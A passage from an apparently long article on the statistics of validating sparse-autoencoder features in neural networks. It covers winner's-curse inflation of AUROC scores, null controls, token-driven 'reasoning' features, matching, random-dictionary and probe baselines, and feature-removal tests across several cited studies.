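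The paper also overstates its result in places. It describes the features that didn't pass as noise, but a feature can fail because another feature carries the same information. AUROC scores each feature alone, whereas knockoffs test whether a feature adds anything to the other 511, so two near-copies of an excellent sentiment feature might both fail. The paper also calls features with strongly negative $W_j$ "actively misleading", although the method relies on unrelated features producing such values by chance.

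### Passing every correction with an inflated AUROC

In the earlier shrinkage model, with 16,384 features and 50 examples per class, the top-scoring feature had an average measured AUROC of 0.80 and an average true AUROC of 0.63. A score of 0.80 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.77, so it also passes Benjamini–Hochberg. It passes the maximum-score permutation test as well. All three tests correctly indicate a real association, but the reported AUROC is still 0.17 too high.

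A strict threshold can even increase the inflation among the features that researchers report. For example, with 50 examples per class, a feature with a true AUROC of 0.65 passes the Bonferroni threshold only about 1% of the time, and its score averages 0.79 when it does. The threshold is above 0.65, so the feature can pass only when its score is too high.

Repantis and colleagues scored their six selected properties again on 80 other questions. All six held up, but the three largest differences in error rate shrank:

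| Rank by size on the first 80 questions | Difference on the first 80 | Difference on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 6 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The three smallest grew, as expected if chance had helped determine the order. Reporting only the top property from the first set would have overstated its effect by 19 percentage points.

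Guo and colleagues combined a correction for many comparisons with held-out data in their study of SAE feature scores. They selected features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts, then made all their estimates on 1,755 others.

### Correcting the estimate

Without enough labels for a held-out split, the researcher has to estimate the bias from the same data that produced it. Subtracting the excess found in shuffled data doesn't work. With 50 examples per class, shuffled labels give a best AUROC of about 0.73, an excess of 0.23 over chance. The earlier feature with a true AUROC of 0.95 among noise features needs almost no correction to its score, but subtracting 0.23 would lower it to about 0.72.

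Shrinkage applies the formula given earlier. To estimate the share of variation that is real, the researcher subtracts the variance due to chance from the total variance of the measured scores, then divides by that total. In the model above, this turns a score of 0.80 into 0.63, which is correct on average. Shrinkage works poorly when the true AUROCs are far from normally distributed. One excellent feature among thousands of useless ones barely changes the variance, so this method would pull its score almost down to 0.5.

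Bootstrap bias correction reruns the search on resampled examples. In each resample, the researcher finds the winning feature and subtracts its AUROC on the original data from its AUROC on the resample. The average of these differences estimates the bias. The method assumes nothing about how the true AUROCs are distributed, but it tends to correct too little because it treats the original scores as the true values, and those scores already include chance error. In the same model, it would estimate a bias of about 0.14 instead of 0.17. If every feature were unrelated to the label, the correction would lower the winner's score from 0.73 to about 0.57, still above its true value of 0.50.

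Inference conditional on selection asks which true AUROCs would make the winner's score unsurprising, given that it had to beat the runner-up. The answer depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the winner scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.055, and its error is normal and independent of the runner-up's:

| Runner-up's AUROC | Corrected estimate for the winner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.91 |
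| 0.79 | 0.60 | below 0 to 0.88 |

The correction changes little when the best feature scores well above the rest, but when the top scores are close, the interval includes every AUROC from 0 to 0.88 and is useless. Close scores are common in large dictionaries, and SAE features are often correlated, which makes the calculation even harder.

Some claims don't require an unbiased score for the winner. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picks the best of several models on a set of questions, then uses the same questions to test whether an updated version is better. The original model's score is inflated, which makes the update's improvement look smaller. They prove that a suitable test keeps false claims of improvement within the chosen error rate if the team decided in advance how to make each update. Similarly, if a new detector beats the chosen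 feature on the labels that were used to choose it, selection bias probably isn't the reason, as long as nobody used those labels to build the detector.

### Null controls and a three-way split

Shuffled labels are one kind of null control, a deliberately meaningless case that a method ought to reject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much it helps to know that a method rejects such cases. One of its experiments trained four SAEs on layers of the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and divided 1,200 passages of Wikipedia text into three parts:

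- 60% for training the SAEs.
- 20% for giving each feature a concept, namely the next token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active.
- 20% for testing whether the feature affected the model's predictions of that token.

A feature passed the second stage if its token was more than four times as common as usual. The study tried four null controls on each SAE: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with noise added, and a feature that hardly ever fired. All 16 controls failed this stage, but they were easy to reject. None made a token more than 1.2 times as common as usual, while the real features they were modelled on made theirs 137 to 187 times as common.

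The third stage took the 150 highest-scoring features from each SAE, removed each feature's contribution to the model's activations, and checked whether this worsened predictions of the feature's token more than other predictions. Of the 405 features that the study could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that had similar firing rates and activation sizes but different concepts. The concepts found in the second stage were therefore informative, but more than half of the tested features failed the third stage after passing the second, even though the null controls had not revealed a problem.

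The removal test misses some real effects, so the 45% isn't an exact measure of how many features were correctly labelled. On the two Pythia-160M SAEs, the test detected 90% of directions constructed to affect the token, and 40% of the features passed. On Pythia-410M, removing the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so this check couldn't validate the test. A second test, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported some features that the first had missed, and 70% passed at least one of the two.

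Another 191 of the 600 features dropped out because their token was too rare in the final 20% of the text. For 118 of them, the token was "send", from the name "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the second part and never in the third. All 140 occurrences were in one article, but shuffling single tokens would still have made those associations look extremely strong.

The researchers wrote down their main comparison before the first run with matched controls, which gave 46% against 7%. After seeing that result, they changed several parts of the procedure, including the three-way split. The later test was therefore only partly planned in advance, but both versions show a large gap between real and control features.

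## What a confirmed separation says about a feature's meaning

Suppose a feature has an AUROC of 0.91 on labels that played no part in choosing it. It is tempting to conclude that the feature represents the concept and that the model uses it. That conclusion depends on three further assumptions:

1. The two classes differ only in the concept, so a feature that separates them must be tracking it.
2. The feature stands out, meaning that a random direction or another simple summary of the activations wouldn't separate the classes about as well.
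3. The model's output depends on the feature.

A larger held-out split can't test any of these, because each could be false even if the feature's true AUROC were exactly 0.91.

### Words that accompany reasoning

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning by comparing ordinary text with text in which a language model works through a problem. The worked solutions also contain words such as "wait", "but" and "let" more often than ordinary text does, so a feature that detects one of these words will separate the classes.

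Ma and colleagues tested how many features could be explained this way. They compared passages of reasoning with passages of general web text, each cut to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 features that best separated the two, usually by Cohen's $d$. The reasoning came from solutions to hard mathematics problems or from answers to general questions. They then tested each feature in three steps:

1. Find the tokens on which the feature is most active in the reasoning text.
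2. Insert a few of them into the web text, either as three single tokens or as one or two short phrases.
3. Measure how much the feature's activation rises, again as Cohen's $d$.

A feature counted as token-driven if the rise was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5. The 22 configurations differed in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score. Between 45% and 90% of features were at least weakly token-driven in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% were in the other eight. The share in the strongest category varied much more, from 1% in Gemma-2-2B to 66% in one layer of Gemma-3-4B.

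The AUROC ranking described earlier, in which no feature held up, was one of those eight. Of its 100 features, 59 were token-driven, 18 partially token-driven and 18 weakly token-driven. But their mean AUROC was only 0.667, so the result may not apply to a feature that scores 0.9. The counts are probably also a little high, because each feature's category comes from whichever way of inserting tokens had the largest effect on it. This matters most for the weak category.

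For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) proposed what each feature detected and generated two kinds of candidate counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but brought the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once there were three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

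This test is strict enough that even a good feature for French might fail after ten rounds of deliberate attack. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning is well established would make the result easier to interpret.

### When the cue and the concept occur together

One reply is that reasoning in text consists of words, so we shouldn't expect a feature to ignore them. A model that writes "wait" is often about to check its work, so a feature that fires there may carry information about both the word and the checking. Inserting "wait" into a news article gives the model an unusual combination of word and context.

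Ma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their tests don't rule out reasoning spread across many features, or features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. They object to treating the separation itself as proof of a reasoning feature.

They also give a mathematical argument for why SAEs might favour the cue. Suppose the model's activation vector on a reasoning passage is

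$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ represents the cue, which every passage shares. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is spread evenly over many other directions and has an average squared length of 1. An SAE with a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

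Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its squared length. The rest of the vector does worse the more directions it occupies:

| Directions sharing the variation | Squared length kept |
|---|---|
| 4 | 72% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |

With 1,000 directions, a typical coordinate is only about 0.03, well below the cutoff of 0.1.

The argument works only if the cue is the only thing that all reasoning passages share. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the SAE would keep that direction just as easily. So the argument explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but it isn't evidence that language models spread reasoning out this way. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

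Whether a response to inserted material counts against a feature depends on the name the researcher gave it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ran a similar test on their neutrino model by adding artificial low-quality pulses to simulated events. The feature for low-quality pulses became more active, and the bright-clean feature became less active. This supports both names, because each feature changed in the direction expected from its name. Many of the features in the reasoning study might pass the same test if they were named after specific words and phrases.

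### Matching the two classes

When researchers know of another variable that differs between the classes, they can match on it. They pair each positive example with a negative one that has a similar value of that variable, discard the unpaired examples and recompute the AUROC.

Suppose 80% of clean events are bright, compared with 20% of noisy ones. A feature that detects only brightness then separates clean from noisy events with an AUROC of 0.80. After the classes are matched on brightness, both contain the same share of bright events, and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

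Matching can also raise a score. Only 20% of clean events are dim, so a feature that fires on all the dim clean events and on no other events has an AUROC of 0.60. If half of the matched events are dim, its AUROC rises to 0.75.

In the neutrino study, matching lowered Feature 640's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.79, which suggests that the matched variables explained some of its separation but not most of it. Matching also raised the AUROC of Feature 1006, a weaker candidate for clean events, from 0.69 to 0.84, slightly above Feature 640's.

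Several other candidates failed. In the discovery data, Feature 946's separation score fell from 0.60 to 0.51 after matching, although clean events had been 15 times as common as usual among its highest activations, so a high enrichment score can evidently come from a confound too.

Matching works only for variables that someone has thought of and measured. It also fails when a variable almost determines the class. For the feature that tracks low-quality pulses, adding the number of good pulses to the matching left no usable pairs, because hardly any event in one class had the same number of good pulses as an event in the other. The feature could therefore still be tracking the number of good pulses instead, despite its matched AUROC of 0.85. Reasoning text would pose the same problem if nearly every passage of reasoning contained at least one of the typical words.

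### Trained and random dictionaries

A feature can also separate two classes without the SAE having learned anything about the concept. A concept often affects a large part of the activation vector, so a random direction may pick up some of it and separate the classes. Unlike separation due to selection bias, this separation may hold on new examples.

For example, suppose two classes differ by six standard deviations along one direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, with equal variation in every direction. A probe that finds this direction separates the classes almost perfectly. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to it has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. The classes still differ by about 0.54 standard deviations along that random direction, which gives a true AUROC of 0.65. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the AUROC could be quite different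 in a real model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this size on Gemma-2-2B. In some of them, they fixed part of the SAE at its random starting values or kept it close to them. They then picked the best single feature for each of several concepts, such as a text's language or sentiment, and used it to classify texts. Accuracy was 0.69 for the restricted SAEs, 0.72 for fully trained ones and 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that a large dictionary can do well on this test through its size alone.

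However, the restricted SAEs were still partly trained. Two of the three versions restricted only the decoder, so the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, could still learn. The version with a random encoder, the closest of the three to a random dictionary, did worse. In one comparison it scored 0.65, while the fully trained SAE and the version with a random decoder both scored 0.70.

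A wholly untrained dictionary did much worse in Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*. Experts had annotated the entry requirements of 1,000 clinical trials with attributes such as pregnancy or allergy. For each of 167 attributes, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and calculated its F1 on the other half. The SAE had a feature with an F1 above 0.5 for 58 attributes, a random dictionary of the same size for 19, and the model's neurons for 5. (There were only 4,096 neurons, against 65,536 features in each dictionary, so part of their deficit may come from having fewer candidates.)

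The SAE's features were also easier to name. One language model named each feature that a probe for trial completion had selected, and a second was given only the name and had to identify the passages that activated the feature. The second model succeeded for 46% of SAE features and 20% of random ones. When the test included passages that activated the feature only weakly, the success rates fell to 25% and 4%.

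Both studies could be right, since Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries learned a good deal despite the restrictions. Shen's result is fairly strong evidence that training an SAE produces more features that match human concepts. But the random dictionary still matched 19 attributes, so an F1 above 0.5 for one attribute doesn't show that the SAE learned a feature for it. It helps to run the same search on a random dictionary and report both scores, much as Klotz and colleagues subtracted an untrained SAE's score.

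A trained SAE can miss most of the features it is meant to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, mainly the most common ones, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance. A search for one of the missing features would still have returned whichever SAE feature scored highest.

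### A feature that detected "keys"

A probe on the raw activations is a different kind of baseline for a feature. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses this baseline in a search for features that predict when GPT-2 small, an early language model, makes a mistake. The model had to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. It got 239 of 300 right.

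Of the SAE's 24,576 features, Feature 17,491 differed most between failures and successes, with a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93. Five-fold cross-validation gave these AUROCs for predicting failure:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

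The single feature contains much less information about failure than the raw activations do. Many SAE features together match the raw activations but give no real advantage over them.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the ranked features as a fixed set, so they apparently ranked them on all 300 prompts rather than within each fold. Ambroise and McLachlan found the same mistake in gene studies. It probably makes little difference to the score of 0.839, because the other leading features separate the prompts almost equally well. The score for the top 100 may be more inflated. The probe on the raw activations involved no such selection, so correcting the mistake would, if anything, favour the probe.

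The feature scored high because it fired on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on almost nothing else. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those prompts but on only 19 of the other 255. A detector that fires whenever "keys" appears would therefore have $p = 42/61$ and $q = 3/239$, for an AUROC of 0.84, so searching the prompts for the word would have worked just as well as reading the model's activations.

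A public catalogue of SAE features describes Feature 17,491 as relating to cryptographic keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that this concept might be interfering with the task, but further tests didn't support the idea. When they generated new prompts from several random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93% of those with "the keys", but Feature 17,491 ranked first for only one of the five seeds. Several features seem to detect the word about equally well, so small differences between the samples determined which one ranked first.

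A feature can have a clear meaning even if a probe scores higher. The probe uses the labels to fit hundreds of weights, so it should usually predict better than one feature. Principal components are in some ways a fairer comparison because, like SAE features, they are computed without labels. In the neutrino study, the tenth principal component separated clean events with an AUROC of 0.846, against 0.911 for Feature 640. For events dominated by low-quality pulses, the same component scored 0.847, slightly higher than the 0.840 of the SAE feature for that concept. The SAE therefore gave a better detector for only one of the two concepts, although it had a separate feature for each.

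Retraining the SAE also shows whether a feature is an accident of one training run. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs from different random seeds and found a counterpart of Feature 640 in each, with AUROCs from 0.874 to 0.996. Three of the four counterparts passed every matched comparison. The feature for low-quality pulses passed in only one SAE, so it is much weaker evidence about the model itself.

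### Removing a feature

Researchers can find out whether a model uses a feature by running a removal test like the one on the Pythia models. They set the feature's activation to zero and compare the effect on the output with the effect of removing other features that fire about as often.

The neutrino model estimates the direction from which a neutrino came. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed single features and measured the increase in its error:

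| Feature removed | What it separates | AUROC | Increase in direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones | 0.91 | 0.03° |
| 171 (from a layer-2 SAE) | Events by depth in the ice | 0.986 | 0.006° |
| 973 | Clean events from noisy ones | 0.56 | 13.5° |

Removing Feature 640 changed the predicted direction about as much as removing unrelated features, which changed it by 0.02° on average, whereas replacing the whole vector with its average changed it by 56°. The feature with by far the largest effect on the output had an AUROC close to chance, so selecting features by AUROC would have missed it.

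Other features may carry the same information as Feature 640, which would explain why removing it had only a tiny effect. To test this, the researchers removed 194 features at once, all of which tend to be less active when an event has more low-quality pulses. The error still didn't increase. Giving noisy events the activations typical of clean ones made no difference either.

The evidence on the depth feature is weaker, because the test changed only the model's summary of the event at layer 2. Later layers could still have computed the depth from the individual pulses.

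Feature 973 is also hard to interpret. Its average activation rises with an event's brightness, but making the feature more or less active than normal increases the error. Accuracy seems to depend on the activation staying near its usual value, which is different from the model using it as a measure of brightness.

If the model's direction estimate doesn't need brightness or cleanliness, its training history probably explains why it represents them. The model learned to predict an event's total charge, which is a measure of brightness, before it learned to estimate direction.

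The researchers then trained a second output on the same vectors to predict the size of the direction error. This output did depend on Feature 640. Removing the feature increased the predicted error by roughly a third, and removing the group of 194 more than doubled it. The effect appeared in all four SAEs. A model can therefore use a feature for one output and not for another. Because the researchers added the second output themselves, this experiment shows that the information is usable, but not that the original model was using it.

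Removing a feature can also fail to settle the question. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed Feature 17,491 at layer 8, GPT-2's score on the 45 "keys" prompts went from three correct answers to two. This didn't repair the failures, and a difference of one prompt doesn't show that it made them worse. The word "keys" almost certainly does cause failures, because the prompts combined names, places and objects at random. Even without the feature, the model could have detected the word through the other features that respond to it, or acted on it before layer 8.

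### Predicting errors and correcting them

Even when changing a feature affects the output, the effect may have little to do with the concept. Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of their top reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. However, large pushes in many unrelated directions might have done similar damage.

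*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) studied features that predict when a language model will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, using eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models. Classifiers using up to 1,000 SAE features predicted errors with an average AUROC of about 0.72. If some of these features cause the errors, changing them should correct at least some answers.

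The researchers first excluded features that seemed to depend on things like the letter of the correct answer or the format of the prompt. They selected 55 of the remaining features and changed them one at a time, setting each to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it. They measured how this changed the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.

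Changing the selected features on the tokens of the question or the answer options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen features. This corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, against 0.058% for random features. The selected features therefore had more influence there, but they were nearly useless for correcting errors. In 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. At the last token of the prompt, changing the selected features moved the margin less than changing random ones did (0.154 against 0.237).

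Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method that selects 100 features to predict errors. A classifier using these features had an average AUROC of 0.775. With 100 randomly chosen features it was 0.761, so the method's selection added very little.

HalluSAE's features had a much larger effect on the output, moving the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average. Yet they corrected only 5 answers in 3,650 interventions, while random features corrected 18 in 9,950. HalluSAE's features were also active on far more of the prompts, which could partly explain their effect on the margin.

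Of the 711 features that HalluSAE's classifiers used, 95.5% failed the researchers' screen for dependence on format and wording. The screen rejects any feature that ranks in the top fifth of features on any of four measures. If the four measures were independent, it would reject 59% of features even if none had a real problem. The much higher observed rate suggests that many of these features predict errors by tracking a question's format or wording.
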